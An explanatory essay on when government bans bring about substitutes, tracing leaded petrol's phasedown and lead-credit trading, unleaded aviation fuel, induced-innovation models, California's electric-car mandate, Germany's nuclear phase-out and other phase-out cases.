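In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. He and Kehoe gave opposing testimony in the Senate the following year. But the law that ended leaded petrol's dominance, the Clean Air Act of 1970, was mainly about smog. It required a 90% cut in cars' emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel.

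GM thought the best way to comply was a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that uses platinum surfaces to turn these pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the platinum. GM had worked on converters since at least 1958, when it still owned part of Ethyl. It sold its share in 1962 and announced in 1970 that it would build cars for unleaded fuel.

The choice of the converter led the EPA to require unleaded petrol in new cars that had one, starting with the 1975 model year. According to Newell and Rogers, the agency also required retailers to offer the fuel and carmakers to install fuel inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit. Unleaded petrol already existed, but few drivers had a reason to ask for it before 1975. Afterwards, every buyer of a car with a converter needed it.

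Many drivers did not consider unleaded petrol a better fuel. The EPA's *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) gives the octane of regular unleaded as 87, against 89 for regular leaded. Unleaded also cost about seven cents a gallon more at the pump, although the EPA thought the real difference in cost was under two cents and attributed the rest to retailers' marketing. In a 1983 survey, the agency found people putting leaded petrol into about 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded, which damaged their catalytic converters. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) names this fuel switching, along with engine tampering, as a major reason for the strict limits that followed.

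The AI consortium proposal was therefore right that government restrictions helped unleaded petrol to overtake leaded. The limit that took effect in 1986 allowed so little lead that Schwartz and colleagues expected leaded regular to cost more to make than unleaded. They thought the price gap at the pump would narrow and might reverse.

### Taking the lead out of leaded petrol

Converters alone would eventually have ended leaded petrol on American roads, as drivers scrapped their older cars. The EPA wanted a faster decline because of evidence that lead harmed health. It announced limits in 1973, when the average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, then lost in 1976 when the full appeals court held that the agency could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. After further delays, the first limits took effect in October 1979. The table gives the limits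 for large refineries, as Newell and Rogers report them.

| From | Maximum average lead (grams per gallon) | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 | All petrol |
| October 1980 | 0.5 | All petrol |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded petrol only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded petrol only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded petrol only |
| January 1996 | Banned for road vehicles | |

In 1982 the EPA made its lead rule stricter by changing what it measured, although the limit itself seems to loosen. Until then, a refinery could comply by making more unleaded petrol, without removing any lead from its leaded grades. Once unleaded was well established, the agency counted only the leaded gallons.

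The 1982 rule nearly relaxed the limits on lead. The Reagan administration had considered doing so, and at first almost the whole refining industry wanted it to. Makers of lead additives argued that the rules were unnecessary because lead would disappear from petrol anyway. Then several large refiners changed their minds. They had already invested in equipment that replaced lead, and strict limits would hurt competitors that had not. This supports the sceptics' view of substitutes, since these firms backed regulation after they had a replacement. But they had bought at least some of that equipment because of earlier rules.

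Small refineries had a real problem. Many lacked the equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead, and installing it cost them more per gallon. The EPA's answer was to let refineries trade. Suppose that the limit is 1.1 grams and a large refinery makes 100 million gallons of leaded petrol with 0.9 grams in each. It has used 20 million grams less than the rule allows:

(1.1 − 0.9) × 100 million = 20 million grams

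It can sell that amount as credits to a small refinery making 50 million gallons at 1.5 grams, which is over the limit by the same amount:

(1.5 − 1.1) × 50 million = 20 million grams

The total amount of lead is the same as if both refineries had met the limit exactly. The refinery that can replace lead cheaply removes more of it, and the other pays for time to catch up.

Refineries began trading lead credits in late 1982. In 1985 the EPA also let them bank credits, so a refinery that cut its lead early could use more in 1986 or 1987. Refineries banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the agency's highest forecast of 9.1 billion. Traded credits rose from about 7% of all the lead in use in the third quarter of 1983 to over 50% by the second quarter of 1987. Newell and Rogers cite estimates that the system saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody can calculate the exact amount because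 the EPA collected no full record of prices.

The EPA had not anticipated the alcohol blenders. These were mainly large service stations that mixed alcohol into leaded petrol, which lowered the lead in each gallon and earned them credits to sell. About 300 of them were reporting trades by the start of 1985, and twice as many a year later. Their reports were full of errors and slowed the agency's enforcement. But alcohol was one of the alternatives to lead from the 1920s, and the blenders were selling it because a rule had finally made it profitable.

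In the last stage of the phasedown, refiners replaced lead with a mix of additives and refinery processes. Additives such as MTBE supplied about a third of the lost octane, and isomerisation supplied about 40%. Most of the rest came from other refinery processes, including reforming and cracking. (MTBE later got into water supplies in California, where ethanol largely replaced it.) Anyone looking for a single cheap additive to replace lead would have concluded that there was no substitute.

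Newell and Rogers also report an estimate that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the fall in lead from petrol between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the remaining fall came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel. The converter therefore did more to reduce lead than the limits designed for that purpose, but the limits sped up the fall. By 1981, the two together had cut lead as much as new cars alone would have by about 1987.

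### Was it worth the cost?

Before setting the limit of 0.1 grams, the EPA checked whether refiners could meet it. Schwartz and colleagues used a computer model that finds the cheapest way for the American refining industry to meet demand. They ran it under the existing limit and the new one, and treated the difference as the cost of the rule. They concluded that refiners could comply with equipment they already had, except perhaps in summer under a very unlikely combination of problems. The agency therefore had good evidence when it acted in 1985 that a substitute was ready for the whole market.

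Their estimates for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars, assume that the rule would stop 80% of the misuse of leaded petrol.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's health | 600 |
| Less pollution from other gases | 222 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Refining costs** | **608** |

Three-quarters of the benefits depend on what were then new studies linking lead to blood pressure. The agency reported these benefits for information but did not base its decision on them. Without them, the total is about $1.9 billion, still three times the cost. The figure for children is low because it covers only medical care and extra teaching for those with the most lead in their blood, and leaves out any lasting damage. A later EPA review of 15 of its economic analyses found that this one had led to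 the largest gain, because it recommended a much stricter rule.

Lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, so cutting it to 0.1 grams would save drivers about $17 a year in maintenance on a car driven 10,000 miles. Across all vehicles, the estimated savings on maintenance and fuel were $1.1 billion, well above the refining costs. If these estimates are right, low-lead petrol would have saved the average driver money overall, even without counting health benefits. But drivers could see the price at the pump, and few would have known how much of a repair bill was due to lead.

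### Older cars and their valve seats

Lead also happened to protect the valve seats in older engines. It left a coating on these metal rings, which the exhaust valves close against. Without the coating, the valves could wear the seats away, a problem called valve-seat recession. Reformed petrol could replace the octane that lead had provided, but it did not protect the seats.

The EPA kept a little lead in the fuel for this reason. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a fact sheet from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reports the EPA's conclusion that engines built for leaded petrol needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams of lead per gallon, which put the limit of 0.1 safely above their needs. The EPA relied on three studies of motor vehicles, and a congressman had asked whether it had considered farm machinery. In 1986 the EPA also ended the trading of lead credits between refineries,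 except for credits already banked, partly because the scheme rewarded refineries for selling leaded petrol with too little lead to protect old engines.

The EPA considered a complete ban from 1988. It estimated that this would cost refiners another $149 million and bring between $193 million and $635 million in benefits, but chose to wait because of the risk to older engines. The ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Leaded petrol had made up 0.6% of sales the year before, so most of the cars that might have needed it were already off the road. The EPA didn't need a substitute that worked in every old car because it could wait for those cars to wear out.

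A study from Argonne National Laboratory, *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal*, found that low-income and Hispanic households with vehicles owned more than the average share of vehicles that needed leaded petrol. The phasedown would therefore cost them comparatively more, but their children may also have gained from it. The average blood lead level in American children under six was 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s, and Kovarik puts it at 3.6 by 1996.

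### Why did other countries take so long?

In 1996 the World Bank recommended that every country phase out leaded petrol. It called the alternatives "commercially available and technically well understood" and estimated that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching. Most of Europe had banned leaded petrol by 2000. Yet Algeria, the last country to ban it, did so in 2021, 25 years after the World Bank's recommendation, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*.

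The knowledge needed to phase out lead was available, and the EPA even helped to pay for a guide, the *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*. The American experience suggests two better explanations for the delay. One is refinery equipment. Small American refineries had trouble because they lacked reforming and isomerisation equipment, and a country that depended on simple refineries would have had the same problem, with no larger refineries to sell them credits. Such a country could import unleaded petrol, but its own refineries would then lose business.

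The other is the catalytic converter, an expensive part that US law required in new cars. Leaded petrol damaged it, so drivers and carmakers had a reason to want unleaded. In a country without such emission rules, drivers would see only a more expensive fuel. The World Bank's tenfold return would go largely to families and health services, while refiners and drivers paid for the change. Governments had to decide that this was worthwhile, and many took a long time.

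Outside pressure helped. In June 2001, 25 countries in sub-Saharan Africa agreed in Dakar, with the World Bank's involvement, to phase out leaded petrol. The former Standard Oil publicly welcomed the plan, 76 years after Howard told the Public Health Service that his company could not in good conscience give up lead. The environmental group NRDC says in *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe* that it spearheaded the worldwide effort, though this is a campaigner's account of its own work. Kovarik reports that Iraq and Jordan were still using leaded petrol in 2005.

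### Aircraft still use it

The American ban of 1996 did not cover aircraft. Jets burn a different fuel, but many small propeller planes have high-compression piston engines that need 100-octane petrol, usually a leaded fuel called 100LL. Knock can destroy an engine, which is far more dangerous in the air than on a road, so regulators have been unwilling to let these planes use lower-octane petrol.

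In 2024 Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to work with the industry on moving piston aircraft to unleaded fuel by 2030. Alaska, where the transition is expected to be harder, has until 2032. The three main candidates for a 100-octane replacement are GAMI's G100UL, Swift Fuels' 100R, and UL100E from LyondellBasell and VP Racing. Ryan reports in *FAA Expands Swift 100R Engine STC* that the FAA does not plan to choose only one of them.

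The FAA can clear a fuel for use by two routes. It can issue a supplemental type certificate, which approves the fuel for listed models of engine and airframe, and each owner needs the certificate. G100UL and 100R have taken this route. The FAA can also authorise a fuel for a large part of the fleet at once, after a joint testing programme with industry. UL100E has been going through that programme, and 100R has recently joined it.

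Swift's fuel made the most visible progress in 2026. Swift Fuels (2026) announced in July that the FAA had approved 100R for about 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframe models. The company says these aircraft use up to 56% of the 100LL burned in the United States. It expects approvals for higher-performance engines to follow in stages until early 2028, so the aircraft that most need high octane will be among the last to get a replacement. In October, Aviation Week's *Swift 100R Unleaded Avgas Approvals Grow In Europe* reported that, according to the company, European and British regulators had accepted some of the American approvals.

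Octane is only one requirement. AviationPros' *NATA Cites ASTM D8631-25 As Key Milestone In Unleaded Avgas Evaluation* (2026) lists knock, durability, performance and compatibility with materials among the things the joint programme examines. A fuel could prevent knock and still be unacceptable if it damaged the seals in an old fuel tank. When the FAA (2026) published its transition plan on 30 July, it was still testing three fuels for compatibility and performance. VP Racing had expected the tests on UL100E to finish by September, according to AVweb's *PAFI UL100E Testing Targets 2026 Completion*.

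Pilots also need fuels that can be mixed, because they may fill up with one at home and another at the next airport. Swift says that 100R mixes with 100LL in any proportion in approved aircraft. That makes it close to a drop-in substitute for those models, but owners of other models cannot legally use it.

The FAA has therefore made the end of leaded fuel depend on a replacement being available. Airports that accept federal grants must keep selling 100LL until safe unleaded fuels for the whole fleet are widely available locally. In the 1970s, the EPA could require unleaded petrol for new cars and leave old ones on leaded, but the FAA has to find a fuel for the aircraft people already own. Ryan's *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* (2026) reports that the FAA's deputy administrator called the schedule aggressive days before the plan's release. The final version keeps the 2030 target,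 but Ryan's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (2026) notes that the detailed schedules for Alaska and the rest of the country remain unsettled. The FAA will update the plan after the first phase of testing.

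## When does a ban bring its own substitute into being?

The FAA will end the use of leaded aviation fuel only once a replacement is widely on sale. Lawmakers can instead set a requirement that existing products cannot meet, so that firms must develop ones that can. This is usually called technology forcing. The Clean Air Act of 1970 did this for car exhausts, and the London agreement of 1990 did it for CFCs.

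Forcing relies on induced innovation, which is research and invention prompted by a rule or price that makes the old technology more expensive to use. The economist John Hicks developed the idea in 1932. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of air conditioners. Innovation made them cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more energy-efficient after oil prices jumped.

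### How one limit can make the next one cheaper

A credible limit starts the process by raising the expected cost of staying with the old product. Firms respond before the limit takes effect because they have to plan their products years ahead. Dugoua argues that the Montreal Protocol was credible because it restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and threatened to ban trade in goods made with CFCs.

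Firms then shift their research to the alternatives. DuPont had shelved its CFC substitutes because they could not compete on price, but a substitute no longer has to match the price of a product that will soon be banned. Costs fall as firms test the alternatives and adapt their factories. Governments may then accept a stricter limit that they had rejected as too expensive.

Dugoua roughly estimates how strongly inventors respond to expected price increases. A 1983 study had estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. Dugoua's lower estimate of the rise in patents is about 135%, which means patents rose by 0.14% to 0.27% for each 1% increase in the projected price. An earlier study of energy prices and energy-saving inventions found responses of 0.06% in the short run and about 0.35% in the long run. If these figures are typical, a small increase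 in costs will lead to only a little more research, and CFC substitutes attracted so much research because firms expected a very large increase.

### Do treaties only codify what is already cheap?

The economist Scott Barrett's 1994 theory of environmental treaties leaves little room for this process. As Dugoua explains it, each country decides how much pollution to cut. It pays the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with every other country, so it would rather let the others make the cuts. No world government can punish a country for leaving a treaty, so the treaty has to be one that its members would choose to stay in.

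Barrett found that large groups of countries keep to a treaty only when cutting pollution is cheap. But then most of them would have done it anyway, so the treaty adds little. Scholars have often used the Montreal Protocol to illustrate this. In 1987 an EPA analysis found that the benefits of controlling CFCs, mostly cancers avoided, far exceeded the costs to industry. Two other economists, Murdoch and Sandler, argued that low costs explained why some countries, the United States above all, had signed.

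Dugoua replies that Barrett's theory treats the cost of cutting pollution as fixed. She proposes modelling the cost of each further cut as dependent on how much countries have already cut. In such a model, a modest treaty can lower the cost of the cuts required by the next one, and countries can eventually agree on targets that were not feasible at first.

Suppose, for example, that a group of countries uses 100,000 tonnes of a harmful chemical a year, and that each tonne removed is worth $10,000 to them. Replacing the first 50,000 tonnes costs $2,000 a tonne. Replacing the rest would cost $20,000 a tonne with today's technology. After several years under a 50% limit, firms have found a way to replace the rest for $8,000 a tonne.

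| Proposal | Cost ($ million) | Benefit ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cut now | 100 | 500 | +400 |
| 100% cut now | 1,100 | 1,000 | −100 |
| Remaining 50%, if costs have not changed | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| Remaining 50%, after costs have fallen | 400 | 500 | +100 |

In this example, governments that compare costs with benefits would at first reject a complete ban but accept a 50% cut. They would accept the rest later, once the cost had dropped to $8,000 a tonne. If it had dropped only to $12,000, they would have stopped at 50%. If everyone had known from the beginning that it would drop to $8,000, a complete ban would have looked worthwhile at once.

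Dugoua describes this change to Barrett's theory in words and does not work out the new model. She also disagrees with him less than it first appears. She accepts that the 1987 targets were modest and that industry thought it could meet them. In her view, governments expected the costs to be low, but they were not, and firms still had to do the research.

The American aerosol ban of 1978 removed a great deal of CFC, but Dugoua finds no sign that it stimulated research on substitutes for other uses. This is a difficulty for her suggestion that past cuts lower the cost of future ones. Spray-can makers switched to existing products, so refrigerator makers learned nothing from them. After 1987, patenting rose long before the 50% cut fell due in 1998. Firms seem to have responded more to the limits they expected than to the cuts they had already made. A small first step is therefore more likely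 to lower later costs if firms believe that more steps will follow.

### When can a government stop pushing?

Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether a government that has pushed research towards a cleaner technology can later withdraw its support. In their model, an economy makes a single final product from a clean input and a dirty one that damages the environment, such as non-fossil and fossil fuels.

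The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, written ε, which measures how readily buyers swap one input for the other when their relative price changes. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the price of the dirty input relative to the clean one reduces the amount of dirty input used, relative to clean, by about 3%. Renewable energy would be a very close substitute for fossil energy if people could store and transport it efficiently. Using less effective transport in order to save energy would be a poor one. If C and D are the amounts of clean and dirty input, the economy's output is

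Y = (C^((ε−1)/ε) + D^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

When ε is above 1, the economy can produce something with no dirty input at all. When it is below 1, it cannot.

Researchers in the model work on whichever input promises more profit. They build on earlier inventions, which favours the more advanced technology, and they prefer the larger market. A high price for the scarcer input has the opposite effect. When ε is above 1, research goes to the more advanced technology. The dirty technology starts out more advanced, so without intervention all research goes into improving it, production of the dirty input grows without limit, and the environment eventually collapses. A large enough subsidy for clean research redirects researchers to the clean technology. Once that technology is far enough ahead, they go on improving it without a subsidy.

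Moving research is not enough, though, because factories may go on using more of the old input even after nobody is improving it. In the long run, production of the dirty input changes in proportion to

A^(1 − ε(1 − α))

where A is the productivity of the clean technology and α is roughly the share of national income spent on machines. As A grows, dirty production falls only if the exponent is negative, which requires ε to be greater than 1/(1 − α). Acemoglu and colleagues set α at one third, so the threshold is 1.5.

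| Relationship between the inputs | ε when α = 1/3 | Is a temporary subsidy enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes: ε ≥ 1/(1 − α) | 1.5 or more | Yes, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
| Weak substitutes: 1 < ε < 1/(1 − α) | Between 1 and 1.5 | No, intervention has to be permanent |
| Complements: ε < 1 | Below 1 | No, only an end to economic growth prevents disaster |

Suppose the clean technology doubles in productivity. If ε is 3, the exponent is −1 and dirty production eventually halves. If ε is 1.2, the exponent is 0.2 and dirty production rises by about 15%, even though all the research is clean. Better clean technology makes the whole economy more productive, which raises demand for the dirty input too. The switch to the clean input outweighs this extra demand only if the two inputs are strong substitutes.

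"Temporary" can still mean a very long time. In simulations of the best possible policy, the clean input took over 90% of the market in 30 years when ε was 10. When ε was 3, this took more than 100 years, even though all research switched to clean technology immediately. Both values are illustrative, and the paper does not estimate the true one.

The result depends on several assumptions. Researchers must follow profits, because no temporary policy would work if they were spread between the two technologies at random. Progress in each technology must build mainly on earlier progress in the same one, so that a lead lasts. The clean technology must also replace the dirty one. In a variant where research can only make existing machines less polluting, the subsidies must be permanent. The model also keeps ε constant, although a substitute may be easy to adopt for the first half of a market and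 hard for the rest, as happened with CFCs.

The model concerns taxes and subsidies, and in it a tax on the dirty sector's profits redirects research as well as a subsidy to the clean sector does. A credible phase-out should have a similar effect, since researchers can expect those profits to end. But penalising the old product without subsidising research into a substitute may be an expensive way to redirect research. In one simulation, a government that only taxed the dirty input had to start with a tax 40 times higher than if it had also subsidised clean research.

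The most important assumption for the argument about bans is that the clean input already exists but is less advanced. The model can therefore explain how a known but inferior alternative catches up, but it cannot show that a ban will produce an alternative nobody has thought of.

### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, required zero-emission vehicles, which have no exhaust emissions, to make up 2% of each large carmaker's sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, call the mandate one of the most daring and controversial air-quality policies ever adopted, and note that some people consider it a failure.

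Only battery-powered cars could meet the requirement. In 1995 the Board asked four battery experts whether the technology would be ready in time. They concluded that only improved lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be available in 1998. Better types, such as lithium-ion and nickel-metal-hydride, could reach commercial production in 2000 or 2001 if nothing went wrong, they said.

In March 1996 the California Air Resources Board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% requirement for 2003. Its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (1996) records one opponent's complaint that GM's EV1 would go only 60 to 70 miles on a charge, cost two to three times as much as a similar petrol car and need new batteries every two or three years, at about $2,000 a time. The Board did not endorse every figure, but it feared that selling large numbers of cars with lead-acid batteries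 could put buyers off electric cars for much longer than five years.

Environmental groups and others replied that the Board was abandoning a method that worked. Some commenters suspected that carmakers and oil companies had colluded to discredit electric cars. Industries had often called CFCs indispensable shortly before replacing them, so the suspicion was reasonable, but the Board itself had chosen the battery experts. Even on an optimistic forecast, production of advanced battery packs would have reached 20,000 a year by 2001, enough for less than half of the roughly 50,000 cars required that year.

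The Board maintained that its 1990 rule had led to significant advances in electric cars, though more slowly than it had expected. It was judging its own policy, and nobody can observe what carmakers would have done without the rule. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) says only that the mandate may have prompted GM to build the EV1.

In place of quotas, seven carmakers signed binding agreements to put up to 3,750 vehicles with advanced batteries on California's roads from 1998. About 1,200 electric cars were registered in the state at the time, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*. The carmakers also promised to sell cleaner petrol cars across the country, and the Board expected this to make up for the main lost pollution cuts by 2010. California could therefore pursue much of its original goal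 without the technology it had tried to force.

The second deadline ran into the same trouble. In 2001 the Board halved its already loosened requirement for 2003 to 2% of sales. WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) treats this as an admission that batteries were still too expensive and too limited. The California Air Resources Board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) puts the new requirement at between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles. The Board then turned towards hybrids, which combine a petrol engine with an electric motor.

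The retreats probably weakened the incentive to innovate that the mandate had created. The Board admitted in 1996 that some firms counting on the 1998 deadline might fail and that others might doubt the Board's commitment. It argued that keeping the 2003 target would preserve most of the incentive, but five years later it cut that target too.

California's rule also differed from a phase-out because it required carmakers to offer electric cars but did not stop anyone from buying a petrol car, so electric cars still had to compete with the product they were supposed to replace. CFC-free refrigerators did not have to be more attractive than the old ones, because buyers in the late 1990s could not choose a new American model that ran on CFCs.

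### Germany's nuclear phase-out

In 2002, the German government adopted a plan to phase out nuclear power. A later government reversed it in 2010, then restored it after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, with 2022 as the final date. Germany had been paying guaranteed prices for renewable electricity since 2000, so the phase-out did not create the market for wind and solar power, though it may have made that market larger and more certain.

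In 2014 researchers telephoned managers at German companies that made equipment for renewable power, and 390 took part, about 36% of those in the industry. *An empirical exploration into the role of phase-out policies for low-carbon energy transitions* (Rogge, 2016) reports how they rated eight policies for their support of renewable electricity, on a scale from 1 to 6. The nuclear phase-out came first with an average of 4.2. No other policy scored above 3.4, and the European Union's emissions trading system, which puts a price on carbon dioxide, scored 2.3.

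These ratings measure what sellers of renewable equipment believed would increase their sales. The survey had no question about how the nuclear phase-out had affected the companies' research. Rogge and Johnstone, in *Exploring the role of phase-out policies for low-carbon energy transitions*, infer an indirect effect by combining two statistical analyses. In one, companies' opinions of the nuclear phase-out helped to explain how credible they found the government's commitment to renewables. In the other, companies that found the commitment more credible spent more on research and development. Looking back, the managers also thought the government's political will had been strongest in 2011 and 2012, just after it restored the phase-out, and had weakened since.

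Neither link shows cause and effect, as Rogge and Johnstone acknowledge. Companies already investing heavily in renewables may have been more inclined to believe in the government. The link between credibility and research spending is also fragile. When the analysis included all the characteristics of government policy together, credibility was no longer significant by itself, only in combination with how consistent companies thought the policies were. Rogge's earlier paper concluded that the phase-out increased spending on innovation, but the evidence supports only the later paper's claim that it "may" have done so.

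Even if the effect is real, a phase-out does not determine what fills the gap. Germany's closure of nuclear plants left room in the electricity market but did not reserve it for wind and solar power. While the government pursued its plans for renewables, coal plants were running at high capacity and pushing up carbon emissions.

### When forcing tends to work

These cases, together with CFCs and leaded petrol, suggest four conditions that make a ban more likely to produce its own substitute. The conditions come from a few well-known examples, so they are better read as questions to ask about a proposed ban than as a tested rule.

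For a ban to bring about its own substitute, firms have to believe the deadline. If they expect the government to give way, they have less reason to pay for research, and the lack of a substitute then gives the government a reason to give way. Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol avoid this problem. A tougher law is not always more credible, because firms may assume that a government will abandon a deadline nobody can meet.

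A ban is more likely to produce a substitute if researchers already know of promising candidates. Chemists in 1987 knew which family of compounds to search, and GM was working on catalytic converters before the Clean Air Act. But California's regulators also knew of candidates, in their case better batteries, and misjudged how much work remained. Their expert panel gave them a better estimate than the one they had in 1990, but it was still optimistic.

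For a ban to bring about its own substitute, some firms must be able to profit from the change, preferably firms large enough to supply the market. DuPont could hope to sell more expensive refrigerants, and refiners that had invested in replacing lead gained from strict limits on it. In California, the companies that had to sell electric cars also sold the petrol cars that those would displace. Solectria, a maker of electric cars, was more enthusiastic and predicted that by 1998 it could sell one with a range of over 100 miles for about $20,000. But the mandate depended on the seven largest carmakers.

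Forcing a substitute is also easier when the extra cost is spread thinly over many users, as it was with refrigerants and unleaded petrol. Few people will campaign against a rule that costs them so little, so a government can more easily keep its deadline. The buyer of an electric car in 1998 would have faced much of the cost of the new technology at once, and could have avoided it by choosing a petrol car.

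## Have phase-outs succeeded without a substitute, or failed with one?

The deadline for ending CFCs helped produce new refrigerants, while California's deadline for electric cars arrived before the batteries were good enough. Two cases with opposite outcomes cannot settle how much a ready substitute matters in general. If a phase-out began without a substitute and was still completed, that would be evidence that a substitute isn't necessary. A phase-out that stayed unfinished even though a good substitute was available all along would suggest that having one isn't enough.

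The table sorts some well-known cases this way. A substitute counts as "in hand" if, when the government made its decision, people could already buy it for the main use at a price most would accept.

| | Old technology gone, or nearly | Slow, partial or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute in hand | Incandescent bulbs; British town gas; British coal power; leaded petrol in American cars | Lead paint; Britain's old energy meters |
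| No equivalent in hand | CFCs in refrigeration; Japan's reactors (for a time) | Belgium's reactors |

Researchers and campaigners discuss these cases because they are striking or well documented. The cases are not a random sample, so the number in each box means little.

Leaded petrol is in the top row because the EPA set its strictest limit only after checking that refiners could manage without lead. CFCs in refrigeration are in the bottom row because governments agreed to end them before the first commercial plant for the main replacement opened. The CFC case refutes the strict claim that a phase-out can succeed only when a substitute is ready, although everyone involved expected the replacement to arrive soon.

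### Bulbs, gas and coal

Incandescent bulbs make light by heating a wire and waste most of their energy as heat. In 2007 the United States approved efficiency standards that conventional bulbs could not meet, and the European Union did the same in 2008, according to *Decline processes in technological innovation systems* (Bento, Nuñez-Jimenez and Kittner, 2025), a study of four declining energy technologies. Shoppers could already buy a near drop-in substitute, the compact fluorescent lamp, which fitted the same sockets and used much less power. By about 2020 incandescent bulbs made up less than 5% of lighting sales worldwide.

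The availability of a substitute does not explain why the United States took longer than Europe to phase out incandescent bulbs, since shoppers in both places had much the same lamps to choose from. Manufacturers had reason to drop the old bulb because newer lamps faced less competition and sold at higher margins. The European manufacturers' federation considered proposing a phase-out before governments had written any rules. In the United States, however, manufacturers and trade associations challenged the standards in court. The Trump administration suspended the ban, and the next administration restored it.

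LED lamps eventually took over, but in 2007 hardly any could light a room as well as an ordinary incandescent bulb. They can now give up to five times as much light as an incandescent for the same power and last fifty times as long. An adequate replacement was available when the phase-out began, and a much better one arrived during the phase-out.

Britain's switch from town gas to natural gas shows that even an excellent substitute can require a lot of work. Town gas, which local works made from coal or oil, was about half hydrogen and contained poisonous carbon monoxide. After natural gas was discovered under the North Sea in 1965, the Gas Council, which coordinated the nationalised industry, decided to replace town gas. According to *Energy technology phase-out* (Kerr and Winskel, 2021), a review of energy cases written to inform Scottish heating policy, natural gas gave more heat and was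 safer, but existing cookers and boilers could not burn it. The Council considered changing the gas to suit them but decided to alter the appliances instead.

Between 1967 and 1977, workers converted around 40 million appliances for about 14 million customers. Each conversion took around ten hours, and a quarter of those done in 1969 needed a return visit. Complaints reached record levels, and the programme cost more than twice the original estimate. It still succeeded, and deaths from gas poisoning fell from 1,193 in 1963 to 250 in 1969. The substitute was available and better than the old product, but existing appliances could not use it until a state-run industry had converted them house by house.

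Coal supplied nearly all of Britain's electricity in the 1950s and 7% in 2017. The government announced in 2015 that it would end coal power by 2025, then brought the date forward to 2024. The last coal-fired power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024. Generators had several substitutes, including gas, nuclear power and renewables. Drax, a large coal plant, converted four of its six coal units to burn biomass.

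Most of the decline in Britain's coal use came before the 2015 announcement. Generators built gas plants in the 1990s because they were cheaper, after governments had withdrawn much of their support for coal mining. European pollution rules and British carbon charges then made coal less profitable. A ban introduced after most users have switched does little more than make the rest switch and prevent anyone from switching back. British coal is therefore weak evidence that bans are effective, though the carbon charges were also government policy and would count as part of the phase-out under a broader definition.

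Ontario had an easier task than most. Its coal plants were old and publicly owned, the province had no coal mines to protect, and gas could replace some of the output. Even so, the government moved the deadline for closing the plants from 2007 to 2009 and then to 2014, because meeting the original date risked making electricity less reliable and more expensive.

### Substitutes that waited for decades

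For centuries, white lead was the usual white pigment in paint. Its dust poisons painters, and children swallow flakes and dust from old walls. By 1921 manufacturers could use other white pigments, such as zinc oxide. That year the International Labour Organization adopted a convention against using white lead to paint the inside of most buildings. The United States never ratified the convention and did not ban lead paint for household use until 1978. Many countries still have no legal limit on lead in paint.

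Other pigments improved and took over much of the market well before the 1978 ban, so a lack of good substitutes does not explain the whole delay. It may explain the early part. Painters valued white lead for its durability, especially outdoors, which is one reason the convention concentrated on interiors. The ban also applied only to new paint. Many houses still have old lead paint on their walls, which better pigments do not remove.

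Condensing boilers, which recover heat from their own exhaust gases, reached the Netherlands and Britain at about the same time, but in 1995 they made up half of boiler sales in the Netherlands and less than 3% in Britain. The boilers available to Dutch customers were no better, but those customers had more help in buying them. The Dutch national gas company and energy agency had supported a prototype, trained installers and subsidised buyers. By the mid-1990s the subsidies had cut the time a boiler took to pay for itself from about seven years to four and a half. Britain caught up after it made condensing boilers compulsory for replacements, from 2005 for gas, and by 2017 two-thirds of households had one.

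Public opposition can also stop a phase-out that has a working substitute. Several governments planned to replace every household's energy meter with a smart meter, which sends readings to the supplier automatically. Kerr and Winskel report that Britain and the Netherlands dropped compulsory replacement after householders objected that the meters threatened their privacy and did little for them. Finland and Italy made the change compulsory with little trouble. The meters differed somewhat between countries, but the outcome seems to have depended mainly on whether people saw the meter as part of the electricity network or as a device for monitoring them at home.

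Electric cars, a current example of a substitute, made up 93% of new car sales in Norway in 2023, 38% in China and 18% worldwide, according to Bento and colleagues. They attribute the slower pace in Germany and Italy to lobbying by domestic carmakers. Norway's tax breaks also made electric cars cheaper there than in the rest of Europe, where they were equally available.

A phase-out can also fail because a substitute that was on sale and popular becomes scarce. In the 1980s Brazil intended to replace petrol with ethanol made from sugar cane, and in 1984 about 90% of the cars sold there ran on ethanol. Then oil became cheaper and sugar more expensive, ethanol production fell, and some drivers could not get fuel for their cars. By the 1990s almost nobody was buying ethanol-only cars.

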